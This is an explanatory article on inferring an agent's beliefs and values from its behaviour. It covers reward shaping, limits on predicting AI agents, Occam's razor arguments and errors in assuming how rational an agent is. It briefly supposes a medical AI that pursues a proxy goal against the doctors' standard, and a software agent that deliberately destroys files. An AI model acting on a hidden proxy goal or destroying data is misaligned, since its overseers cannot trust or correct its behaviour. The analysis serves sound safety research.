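The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. To find out what this does to the policy, guess that the value of each state falls by exactly its potential, so that V_h(s) = V(s) − h(s). The value of an action is then

Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) − h(s′)]

= r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − h(s)

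= Q(s, a) − h(s)

The potentials of the next states cancel. The value of every action in state s falls by the same amount, h(s), so the value of the state also falls by h(s), which confirms the guess. The differences in value between actions don't change, so the policy doesn't either. Rawat and Rust credit this result to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and others, who called the change potential-based reward shaping. If the agent also allows for its own random choices when it plans, rewards related by this change are the only ones that produce the same policy.

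We can set the potential h(s) to V(s), the value of the state to the original agent. If that agent allows for its own random choices and β = 1, the new reward for each action is log π(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. By the formula above, the value of every state is now V(s) − V(s) = 0, so the future never affects the new agent's choices.

If the future is worth nothing to this agent whichever state it reaches, its beliefs about where its actions lead don't affect its behaviour, so the same reward explains its policy whatever it believes about the dynamics. Unless the observer restricts the rewards, any softmax policy is consistent with any belief about the dynamics.

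### The belief inside an instrumental value

Reward shaping often turns something the agent wants as a means into something it wants for its own sake. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. A program using inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself.

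Suppose Miriam considers catching flu a loss of 10 and getting the injection a loss of 1, and she thinks the vaccine reduces her chance of flu from 50% to 10%. The lower risk is worth (0.5 − 0.1) × 10 = 4 to her, so getting vaccinated gives her a net gain of 3. The 10 comes from her values and the 0.4 from her beliefs about the vaccine. As with the folder, her choice depends only on their product.

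Now set γ = 1 and choose potentials of −5 for Miriam before she decides, −5 if she stays unvaccinated, −1 once she is vaccinated, −10 if she catches flu and 0 if she stays well. The new reward for having the injection is −1 + (−1) − (−5) = 3. The new reward for skipping it is 0 + (−5) − (−5) = 0, and the new reward for catching flu is −10 − (−10) = 0. This second Miriam enjoys vaccination and doesn't mind flu. At β = 1, the two Miriams behave alike as long as the vaccine works:

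| | Miriam who dislikes flu | Miriam who likes vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the injection | −1 | 3 |
| Reward for catching flu | −10 | 0 |
| Chance of vaccination if the vaccine works | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of vaccination if it is useless and she knows it | 27% | 95% |

The potentials cancelled because the shaped reward used the same dynamics as the agent's planning. The second Miriam's 3 includes the vaccine's effect on flu, and stays at 3 when that effect disappears. Rewards that are equivalent in one environment can therefore lead to different policies in another, as Rawat and Rust point out.

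Ignorance alone could make the first Miriam look like the second. If the vaccine had stopped working and she hadn't heard, she would still get vaccinated 95% of the time, as though she liked it. De Font-Reaulx raises a similar case in which someone values smoking only because he wrongly thinks it has almost no effect on his health. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help this person smoke.

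Machines trained by IRL can have the same problem. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Justin Fu and others with a simulated four-legged "ant". In learning from demonstrations, one method mixed the ant's goal with the dynamics of its body, and it failed completely when the researchers disabled two of the ant's legs. A second method learned the reward separately from a potential, and with that reward the ant developed a new crawling gait. The researchers proved that the second method separates the reward from the potential correctly, but only for cases where the outcome of each action is certain and the reward depends on the state, not the action.

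Economists usually solve the problem by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state, which they call an anchor. In the three-state example, this supplies the three missing numbers. Rawat and Rust warn that if an anchor is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong even though they fit the behaviour perfectly. For example, someone with flu has only one "action" available, being ill. An observer who anchors the reward for this at zero will infer that Miriam likes vaccination.

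De Font-Reaulx thinks that machines should represent how people's values depend on one another. An observer that already knows that people dislike flu, and that vaccines prevent it, would probably identify Miriam's beliefs and values correctly when she gets vaccinated. But it would need to learn those facts from something other than her decision to get vaccinated.

### Predicting an agent in a new environment

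An observer often cares more about what an agent will do next than about what it believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how well past behaviour can predict future behaviour. They start with assumptions that favour the observer. The agent always picks the action it expects to have the best outcome, the observer knows which outcome the agent is trying to achieve, and the observer has seen the results of every action in the training environment. They also assume grounding, which means the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions in training are correct.

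Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Two fifths of the patients have a particular level of blood pressure. Among these, A works for half and B for all. Among the other three fifths, each treatment works for a third. Overall, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. The AI knows this, so it prescribes B.

Now suppose that the AI has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them the blood pressure that two fifths of patients had naturally. A worked for half of the patients who had this blood pressure naturally, and B worked for all of them. Those rates may not hold for the new patients, because the earlier ones may have differed from other people in fitness or other ways that nobody recorded, and the treatments may have worked because of that. Bellot and colleagues describe two models that the AI might have learned. In the first,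 A would now work for 20% of patients and B for 80%. In the second, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. Both models predict every result in training correctly, but under the new conditions B is the better treatment in the first model and A is better in the second.

The observer can still put limits on what the AI believes. The second drug changes nothing for the two fifths of patients who already had the right blood pressure, and they contribute 0.4 to B's success rate and 0.2 to A's. Either treatment might work for all or none of the other three fifths, who therefore add between 0 and 0.6 to each rate. The AI may believe that B is better by up to (0.4 + 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.8, or that A is better by up to (0.2 + 0.6) − 0.4 = 0.4, so the observer cannot tell which treatment it believes is better.

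The same calculation shows that the observer can rule out A only if B's advantage among the unaffected patients is larger than the share of patients who are affected. Here the advantage is 0.2 and the share is 0.6, so the observer cannot rule it out. Suppose instead that 90% of patients had already had the right blood pressure, and that B's successes within that group made up 80% of all patients and A's made up 20%. B's overall advantage would then be at least 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A. If A were dangerous, this would guarantee that the AI avoided it, and the observer would not need to know which model of the world the AI had learned.

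Relaxing the assumptions makes prediction harder. When Bellot and colleagues let the AI's beliefs about training be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the bounds fell from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI ignores small differences between actions, the observer can rule out an action only when another is better by more than the AI ignores. Knowledge of causes makes prediction easier. If the observer and the AI both knew that no hidden factor linked blood pressure to the outcome, the success rates of 50% and 100% would carry over, and the AI would choose B. Bellot and colleagues show that weaker knowledge of this kind also tightens the bounds, as does watching the AI in several environments.

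### Changes that nobody has described

The observer knew exactly what the second drug did, but people can often tell an AI only that something will be different, for example that patients at a new hospital have different blood pressure for unknown reasons. Bellot and colleagues prove that in such cases the observer cannot rule out any action, whatever the agent did in training. The bound for every pair of actions is −1, the lowest possible value.

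In the medical example, the AI might suppose that the change gives every patient the blood pressure they would not otherwise have had. The training data contain no results for these patients in that condition, so the AI could believe A works for all of them and B for none, or the reverse.

Some information about the new environment can help. Suppose the new patients are older, and the observer and the AI both know that 90% of them have the blood pressure that 40% had in training, but not why the share rose. For patients with that blood pressure, the bounds are then −0.55 for B and −1 for A. The observer now knows that the AI cannot think B is worse than A by more than 0.55, but still can't rule out either treatment.

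Some of an agent's beliefs remain hidden even in the training environment. Among the patients with the other blood pressure, each treatment works for a third. The AI may think that both treatments help the same patients, in which case choosing B over A harms no one. Or it may think that they help different patients, in which case choosing B harms the third of the group who would have done well on A. Both beliefs predict the same success rates, so the observer can only work out a range for how much harm the AI thinks it is causing.

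Bellot and colleagues find that behaviour shows even less about an AI's beliefs about fairness. They consider how much the AI thinks a patient's outcome would have differed if the patient had belonged to another group, such as a different sex or race. Behaviour never rules out that the AI thinks the outcome would have been the same, so an observer cannot prove from behaviour that the AI believes it is treating people unfairly. The observer also cannot prove that the AI believes its treatment is close to fair.

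### A goal that matched in training

The analysis so far assumes that the AI wants what the observer thinks it wants. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned a proxy, a different goal that correlated with the intended one during training. The doctors measure success with a biomarker, while the AI pursues its own idea of health. The observer knows only that when the biomarker is good, the probability that the AI also counts the patient as healthy is at least α.

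With the second drug, B's success by the AI's own standard is at least 0.4α, but A's could be as high as 1, so the bound for B is 0.4α − 1. The bound for A is 0.2α − 1. At α = 0.9, these bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. At α = 0, when the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, both are −1 and the behaviour doesn't help the observer. Even at α = 1, the bound for B is −0.6, compared with −0.4 when the observer knows the goal, because the AI might also count some patients with a bad biomarker as healthy.

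Suppose the hospital starts using the second drug. B would now work for 80% of patients and A for 20%, but the AI prescribes A. It may want patients to recover but believe the second model, in which A works for 80%. Or it may know that A will usually fail by the doctors' standard, but prefer A because it does better by the AI's own standard. Showing the AI the results would change its prescriptions only in the first case.

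## Does choosing the simplest explanation settle the matter?

When two theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. An observer could likewise choose the simplest combination of beliefs and values that explains an agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this will not work. Their observer must also infer how the agent plans, and ambiguity remains even when the planning is known.

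Suppose a backup index has a tick beside every folder that has a backup. A software agent keeps the ticked folders and deletes the unticked ones, so it deletes only files that nobody can recover. The agent may be careful but mistakenly think a tick marks a folder that still needs backing up. Or it may understand the index and want to destroy the files.

Suppose the careful agent values freeing space at 1 and destroying an only copy at −10. Because it misreads the index, it thinks deleting a ticked folder is worth 1 − 10 = −9 and deleting an unticked one is worth 1. The malicious agent has the same values with the signs reversed, −1 for freeing space and 10 for destroying an only copy. It knows that deleting a ticked folder is worth −1 to it and deleting an unticked one is worth −1 + 10 = 9. Both agents keep the ticked folders and delete the others.

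### Any values can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a pair (p, R), where p is the planner and R is a reward function with values between −1 and 1. A pair fits the policy π if p(R) = π, meaning the planner turns R into π. They count false beliefs as part of the planner, so the misread tick belongs to p. Asking whether the agent is ignorant or malicious therefore means asking how to split the explanation of π between p and R.

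They assume the observer knows the whole policy and the true dynamics of the environment, so further watching would add nothing. Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no values. The agent with the index might treasure the photographs, hate them or care only about the colour of the folder icons, and for each of these, some planner would produce the same deletions.

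The gap also appears in Bayes' rule. To infer values, the observer needs the probability of the policy given those values, which is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

where the sum runs over planners. Without a prior P(p) over planners, this probability has no definite value. An observer who assumes softmax choice with accurate beliefs supplies such a prior by giving every other planner a probability of zero. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the situation to David Hume's argument that no set of facts about what is the case implies what ought to be the case.

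An assistant that acts on the wrong values could do a lot of damage. Its regret is the difference between what the best policy would achieve by the person's real values and what the assistant's own policy achieves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and others, which shows that for any policy π,

max Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max Regret(π′, R)

The maximum on the left is over reward functions, and the one on the right is over both policies and reward functions. So whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret.

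Reversing the reward shows why. Let M be the worst possible regret, reached when someone follows π′ and the true reward is R. The amount by which π falls short of the best policy under R, plus the amount by which it falls short of π′ under −R, equals M, so at least one of these amounts is M/2 or more. Other policies may do better than π′ under −R, which would only increase π's regret there, so π's regret is at least M/2 under one of the two rewards.

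For example, suppose an assistant can restore a folder, shred it or do nothing. One possible user values these at 1, −1 and 0, and another at −1, 1 and 0. If the assistant can't tell which user it has, it can do nothing, which gives a regret of 1 either way, half the maximum of 2. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean a bad outcome is likely.

### Explanations that only copy the behaviour

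Learning theorists have many results of this kind, called "no free lunch" theorems, and usually get around them by giving simpler hypotheses a higher prior probability. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. A simplicity prior gives each explanation a weight of 2 to the power −K, so each extra bit halves the weight.

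The agent with the index has a policy with only two states, ticked and unticked. Five of the pairs that fit it are:

| Explanation | What the agent values | How it plans |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 1 for freeing space, −10 for destroying an only copy | Picks the action it expects to be best, but reads ticks backwards |
| Malicious | −1 for freeing space, 10 for destroying an only copy | Picks the action it expects to be best, and reads ticks correctly |
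| Indifferent planner | 0 for everything | Keeps ticked folders and deletes unticked ones, whatever the reward |
| Greedy planner | 1 for keeping a ticked folder or deleting an unticked one, 0 otherwise | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Anti-greedy planner | −1 for keeping a ticked folder or deleting an unticked one, 0 otherwise | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

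Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. The indifferent planner contains the whole policy and ignores the reward. The greedy planner contains almost nothing, and its reward function contains the whole policy. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* uses the same reward, which gives 1 for whatever the policy does, to show that any agent can count as maximising expected utility. The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with two minus signs, which cancel. None of these pairs helps an operator decide whether to explain the tick or shut the agent down.

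The degenerate pairs are also nearly as simple as an explanation can be. Applying p to R produces the policy, so a program for any pair that fits becomes a program for the policy once a short instruction to apply p to R is added. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy. A few lines of code also turn a program for the policy into a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, for example, the reward function runs the policy and returns 1 if the action matches, and the planner loops over the actions and keeps the one with the highest reward.

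Suppose the shortest program for a realistic policy takes 10,000 bits, and each of these conversions adds at most 50. Every pair that fits must then take at least 9,950 bits. The degenerate pairs take at most 10,050, so they are within 100 bits of the simplest explanation.

It is also hard to distinguish values from their opposites by simplicity. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that responds to a reward function as p would to its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), and the pair (−p, −R) fits whenever (p, R) does. If (p, R) describes someone who competently pursues her values, (−p, −R) describes someone with the opposite values who fails at every opportunity, and the second description adds only two minus signs. In the tick example, the misreading has the same effect as a minus sign in front of the planner, which is why the ignorant agent can look like a competent vandal.

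### How much of the argument is proved

Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language reasonable if converting a pair to a degenerate one, or reversing its signs, adds at most a small number of bits, c. They prove that, in such a language, the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair that fits, and reversing a pair's signs changes its complexity by at most c bits. They conjecture that the right explanation is more complex than these, but have only informal arguments for this, partly because "right" here means consistent with human judgements about what is rational, which nobody has formally defined.

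One argument is that human biases are complicated to describe. In experiments on anchoring, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much that person will pay for something. An adequate description would have to include the size of this effect, who is more prone to it, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about which choice in a puzzle is rational after hearing an argument. Dividing behaviour into a planner and a reward therefore involves decisions that the behaviour does not settle. Finally, people have long looked for a simple way to make this division and have not found one.

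These arguments are weaker than the theorems. They show that the right explanation is complex, but they would need to show that it is more complex than the shortest program for human behaviour, which is also complex. If people act as they do because they have beliefs, values and biases, the shortest program may well work by representing these. The right pair would then be about as simple as the policy, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer than the policy because they would have to contain it.

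A similar trick is available in physics, where a "law" could list everything that ever happens, yet physicists can still use simplicity to find better laws. Inferring values is different because the right pair also determines how far each of a person's actions falls short of what she wants, while the degenerate pairs give every action the same shortfall. Unless some short rule can calculate the real shortfalls from the policy, the right pair must contain extra information. Nobody has found such a rule so far, which is some evidence that none exists.

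Even if the conjecture is false, the pair with reversed signs is still only c bits away. That could be a large difference in probability, since 10 bits amount to odds of about 1,000 to 1. But which pair is favoured depends on the language. If the language has a built-in command for finding the largest number in a list, the shortest program may store rewards and maximise them. If the command finds the smallest number instead, the shortest program may store penalties and minimise them. An observer who read these penalties as rewards would conclude that the agent likes what it avoids.

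In most uses of Occam's razor, the choice of description language matters less as evidence accumulates. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, note that when predicting a system's behaviour, a long enough record quickly outweighs the bias in the prior. But if two pairs predict exactly the same actions, observing more actions never changes their relative odds.

Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Counting running time as well as length doesn't penalise the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. The greedy pair does take longer, because its reward function has to run the policy once for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann describe a way to rewrite the pair that avoids the extra running time. Limiting only the complexity of the reward still allows the indifferent planner, whose reward is zero, and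 limiting only the complexity of the planner still allows the greedy one. An observer could require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but a degenerate pair can meet this requirement by using the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in the rest.

### Looking inside the agent

A policy gives the agent's actions but not the computation behind them, and two programs with the same output may work quite differently. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding, so the better hand wins the money.

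She may want the money and have estimated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. The second explanation reverses both the belief and the value in the first, but the action is the same, as in the tick example.

Armstrong and Mindermann write a program for each version of Alice. If she wants money, her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. If she wants to please Bob, her program estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone who reads the code can see which Alice is playing, even though both programs call on this hand.

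This only works if the variables mean what their names suggest. If the number labelled "chance of winning" in the second program were really an estimate of the chance of losing, the program would call when it expected to win, so it would be trying to win money after all. Human brains and trained neural networks have no labels, so the observer must work out what each internal quantity represents, perhaps by checking whether it rises when Alice is dealt better cards. Internal evidence can still rule out many explanations. For example, a program that estimates a probability and compares it with a threshold is not the indifferent planner, which just looks up what to do.

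The observer could also watch Alice play when she has seen Bob's cards. If she then calls only with the better hand, she presumably wants to win. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that we could tell what a human wants this way, but add that we already assume a great deal when we interpret other people. For example, we assume that Alice believes what she has seen, and that she isn't trying to lose and failing.

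### Scoring a goal by how well the behaviour serves it

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, disputes Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion and proposes a way to infer goals from behaviour alone. The idea is that a goal explains a policy well if the goal is simple and the policy is unusually good at achieving it. In the version where the observer already knows the agent's prior beliefs, the score of a goal U for a policy π is

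min K(π′) − K(U)

where the minimum is over all policies π′ that achieve U at least as well as π does. A goal scores highly if it is short to describe but only a long program could serve it that well. The observer looks for the goal with the highest score.

Suppose a program plays Go well and its policy takes 10 million bits to describe. The goal of winning, including the rules, takes 10,000 bits, and the shortest program that wins as often takes 5 million, so winning scores the difference, 4,990,000. The greedy planner's goal, doing whatever the program does, takes about 10 million bits, and the shortest policy that achieves it is no longer than that, so it scores about zero or less. The goal of losing also takes about 10,000 bits, but a program that resigns at once takes perhaps 100 and loses more often than this one, so losing scores about −9,900.

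The example assumes the measure of complexity counts computing time, which Kolmogorov complexity does not. With unlimited time, a short program could play perfect Go by checking every possible continuation, so the score for winning would fall close to zero. A commenter on Kosoy's article raises a similar problem, and Kosoy replies that this version is a toy model and that a realistic one would have to account for computing time.

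Kosoy also conjectured that if a policy is ideal for two different goals, those goals must be equivalent in a certain sense. A reader asked whether one could change a goal in a situation the agent never enters, and Kosoy accepted that this refutes the conjecture as stated, though a revised version may hold. A more serious limitation applies to agents that act badly, because Kosoy expects the goal to be fully recoverable only when the agent is already close to ideal. The further an agent falls short of its goal, the less its behaviour reveals about it.

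The score also favours competence. In the tick example, if the observer assumes that the agent reads the index correctly, its behaviour is perfect for a vandal and worse than random for someone who cares about the photographs. Kosoy's fuller version searches over the agent's prior beliefs as well as its goals, and subtracts the complexity of both, so it can represent a careful agent that misreads ticks. But misreading a tick and reversing a value both have very short descriptions, so the score gives little reason to choose between them.

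### Rationality and charity as assumptions

Orseau and colleagues consider the earlier question of whether a system has goals at all. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting something by treating it "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. Newton's laws explain a falling stone's path better than a desire to reach the ground does. For a thermostat, the mechanical rule "heat when it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "try to keep the room at this temperature". For a strong Go program, saying that it wants to win is much simpler than listing its millions of internal numbers.

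Their method compares two explanations of a moving triangle in a small grid with walls and four balloons. As a "device", the triangle reacts only to what is in front of it and to its own last move. As an "agent", it heads for one of the balloons but sometimes takes a wrong step. Starting from even odds, Orseau and colleagues calculated how well each explanation predicted several paths. Converted into odds, some of their results are:

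| Path | Better explanation | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Going round in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Taking 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The third path shows that an agent can perform badly and still be recognisable as an agent. In another test, the verdict depended on what the observer assumed agents could do. The triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. "Agent" was far more likely than "device" if the observer allowed for agents changing goals, but "device" was more likely by about a trillion to 1 if the observer did not.

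The greedy planner's trick fails here because Orseau and colleagues allow only four goals, and doing whatever the triangle does is not one of them. They also assume in these tests that an agent knows the grid's layout, so a triangle that was wrong about where the walls were would look erratic. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) takes a similar approach with a mouse looking for cheese. The paper chooses a candidate goal, such as getting the cheese, works out how a mouse pursuing that goal would behave, and measures how well this predicts what the mouse does.

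*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises the intentional stance as roughly the view that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, only whether it is more or less useful to describe it as one. If that view is right, an observer who rejects the anti-greedy planner is not overlooking a possible truth about the agent, because "someone who always does the opposite of what she wants" is not a useful description of anybody. But the careful and malicious agents are both rational given their beliefs, so the intentional stance is compatible with either description.

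Philosophers of language met a similar problem when they asked how to interpret a completely unknown language. W. V. O. Quine imagined a translator who can observe only the speakers' behaviour and surroundings, and concluded that no translation is uniquely correct, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains. What someone says depends on both what he believes and what his words mean. A man who points at snow and says "Schnee ist weiss" may mean that it is white, or he may mean that it is black and be wrong about its colour.

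Quine's student Donald Davidson thought that an interpreter needs a principle of charity. N. L. Wilson first proposed the principle as a rule for interpreting names, which takes a name to refer to whatever makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. In Davidson's version, the interpreter must interpret the speaker as broadly consistent and right about his surroundings. The philosopher Henry Jackman defends the principle as part of what interpreting someone involves, not as an extra claim about how truthful people are.

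Davidson also relied on the fact that an interpretation has to work for a whole language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* considers a theory on which "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. Snow is white and grass is green, so that claim is true and doesn't refute the theory by itself. But if "Schnee" meant grass, it would be hard to explain why speakers point at snow and say "Das ist Schnee!" More evidence of this kind can rule out a strange translation but not the degenerate pairs, because they fit everything the agent does.

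Charity does separate the careful agent from the malicious one, but the answer depends on whether the observer applies it to the agent's beliefs or to its values. An observer who assumes that the agent is right about its surroundings will conclude that it understands the ticks and wants to destroy the files, while one who assumes that it wants roughly what people want will conclude that it has misread the index. With a new colleague, most of us would suspect a misreading, because we know that people misread symbols much more often than they deliberately destroy each other's photographs. We learned this from experience with people, and it may not apply to software.

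### How many assumptions are enough?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as rational or valuable, which observation alone cannot supply. People often agree about one another's mistakes and motives, so they must share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope a small set will be enough, with data providing the rest.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes a related argument in *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard*. Christiano imagines an observer who has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open, even though it leaves out the practical difficulties of collecting data and computing an answer.

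People usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but even a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a machine to imitate that person, mistakes included. To do better, the machine must identify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and predictive accuracy does not show this. Christiano therefore calls the model of human error "the main affair". A simple error model may be good enough for driving from one place to another, where people act almost rationally, but probably not for designing a city. Looking for whatever the brain is optimising might not help either, since the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which is not what most people mean by their values.

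*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) rejects the idea that the theorem implies we can never know what anyone wants. On an optimistic view, people could label a few examples, such as one case of anchoring as a bias, and a learning system could work out the general categories. It could then learn about human values from psychology papers and novels. Without labels, these texts are just more behaviour, because the system has no reason to believe what people write about their wishes. On a pessimistic view, a few labels would not be enough. Armstrong thinks anchoring is more like a taste than like other biases, such as believing after an event that one saw it coming, so a system might generalise wrongly from the examples. The theorem doesn't determine which view is correct.

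It also does not show that inference fails once the observer makes modest assumptions. Every successful inference described so far relied on some, for example that a tennis player wants to win, or that a student on his way to lunch acts sensibly given his beliefs. Adding one plausible bias to the model of the agent can correct a bad inference, as adding hyperbolic discounting did in Steinhardt and Evans's example of a procrastinator.

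In the tick example, suppose an operator tells the agent what a tick means, and from then on it keeps the unticked folders. An observer who assumes that the message changed the agent's beliefs but not its values can conclude that the agent was careful and had misread the index. Behaviour alone cannot justify this assumption, since the message might have changed what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss the same ambiguity in advertising, where someone who buys a product after seeing an advert may have learned something useful or been manipulated. The ambiguity is a much more serious worry with an advert designed to change what people want than with a note explaining a symbol.

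## What goes wrong when the observer misjudges how rational the agent is?

An observer has to assume something about how an agent plans, and the assumption is rarely exactly right. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. Misspecification often does little harm, because a slightly wrong model can still predict well. But the data never include the agent's values, so an observer can predict its actions well and still be wrong about what it wants.

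### Good predictions from the wrong values

Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task, such as revising, to achieve an important goal on day 100, such as passing an exam. One observer thinks she enjoys revising, and gives a 99% chance each day that she will revise. A second observer knows that she dislikes revising and wants to pass the exam, but underestimates how reliably she acts on this, so it gives only a 90% chance each day that she will do the right thing, which is to revise on the first 99 days and sit the exam on day 100.

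The first observer gives the whole record a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037. The second gives it 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000027. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 140 to 1 in favour of the observer with the wrong values. The second observer would need a daily probability of about 94.6% to match the first.

The mistake matters once circumstances change. If she could pass the exam without revising, the first observer would still expect her to revise, and an assistant relying on that observer's conclusion might find her more to revise. One objection is that real revision reveals the goal, since people study what the exam covers. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but not decisive. Linguists had a similarly reasonable expectation that language models representing grammar as a tree would predict text better than models treating it as a sequence of words, but the tree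 models did worse.

In another of their examples, Alice procrastinates on a tedious task until the last of nine possible days. As with the promise to comment on a friend's paper, an observer who ignores hyperbolic discounting at first concludes that she hardly cares. But when she finishes the task, the observer's estimate of how much she cares returns almost to its starting value, because the observer now attributes the whole delay to noise.

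Observers can also be wrong about what an agent is able to do. If the agent that deleted the photographs had no permission to move them to another drive, an observer who thought it had permission would conclude that it preferred deleting them to moving them.

### Errors that do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions about planning an observer can afford. Let g be the agent's real planner and f the planner that the observer assumes. An agent with reward function R follows the policy g(R), and the observer settles on some reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The observer's assumption is robust to the error if every R′ it could settle on is close enough to R. (The definition also requires that f would give good answers if it were correct, and that the agent never follows a policy f says is impossible.)

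The weaker sense of "close enough" requires R and R′ to have the same best policies, and the stronger sense requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

Under softmax choice, an error in β passes even the stronger test. The policy reveals differences in value through

log [π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)] = β × [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)]

If the agent's β is 2 and the observer assumes 1, the observer will think every difference in value is twice as large as it is. Doubling the whole reward function would have the same effect, which wouldn't change how policies rank against each other. Skalse and Abate prove that an error in β is the only error a softmax observer can make without risking a wrong ranking of policies.

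This holds only if the observer can rescale the whole reward function. In the deleted-folder example, the value of freeing space was fixed at 1. Suppose the agent knows there is no backup, has β = 2 and deletes 73% of the time, so deleting is worth 0.5 to it. An observer who underestimates its reliability and assumes β = 0.5 will infer that deleting is worth 2. Freeing the space accounts for only 1 of that, so the observer will wrongly conclude that the agent is malicious and values destroying the photographs at 1.

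The weaker test allows more errors. A softmax observer will correctly identify the best policies if the agent is always more likely to take its best action than any other, and has some chance of taking every action. This covers an agent that does the best thing nine times out of ten and otherwise picks at random, or one that is careful in some situations and careless in others. It doesn't cover the short-sighted agent, which usually deletes the photographs even though keeping them is better by its own values. An observer who assumes perfectly optimal behaviour fails both tests if that assumption is wrong at all.

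### Small errors that can do great harm

The same paper showed that an error in the discount factor or the dynamics can change the best policies as well as the ranking. Two years later, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that a nearly correct assumption does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate had presumed in the earlier paper that it would still give one, but left the question open.

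The later paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so an inferred reward at that distance from the true one gives the observer almost no information. If actions affect what happens next, an observer that has the discount factor even slightly wrong cannot guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true rewards is below 0.5.

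Skalse and Abate explain why with three states. From the first state, an agent can go straight to the third or go through the second. Take any reward function, add γx to the reward for the step from the first state to the second, and subtract x from the reward for the step from the second to the third. This is reward shaping with a potential of x in the second state and 0 elsewhere, so an agent with discount factor γ behaves the same under both reward functions. But for an agent with a different discount factor γ′, the value of the longer route changes by

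γx − γ′ × x = (γ − γ′) × x

Since x can be as large as we like, this change can outweigh every other reward, however close γ′ is to γ.

Suppose students choose between a job worth 0 and a course that has a cost now and a benefit a year later. With β = 1, they choose the course 73% of the time, so it must be worth 1 to them. An observer who assumes a yearly discount factor of 0.99 might infer a cost of 98 and a benefit of 100, since 0.99 × 100 − 98 = 1. If the students' discount factor is really 0.97, the course would be worth 97 − 98 = −1 under those rewards. An assistant that used the inferred rewards with the correct discount factor would advise against the course.

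The inferred benefit is only about 2% too low, but that reverses the advice because the cost and benefit nearly cancel. If the course had cost 1, the same error would have changed its value only from 1 to 0.96. The theorem allows rewards of any size, so it has to cover the worst cases.

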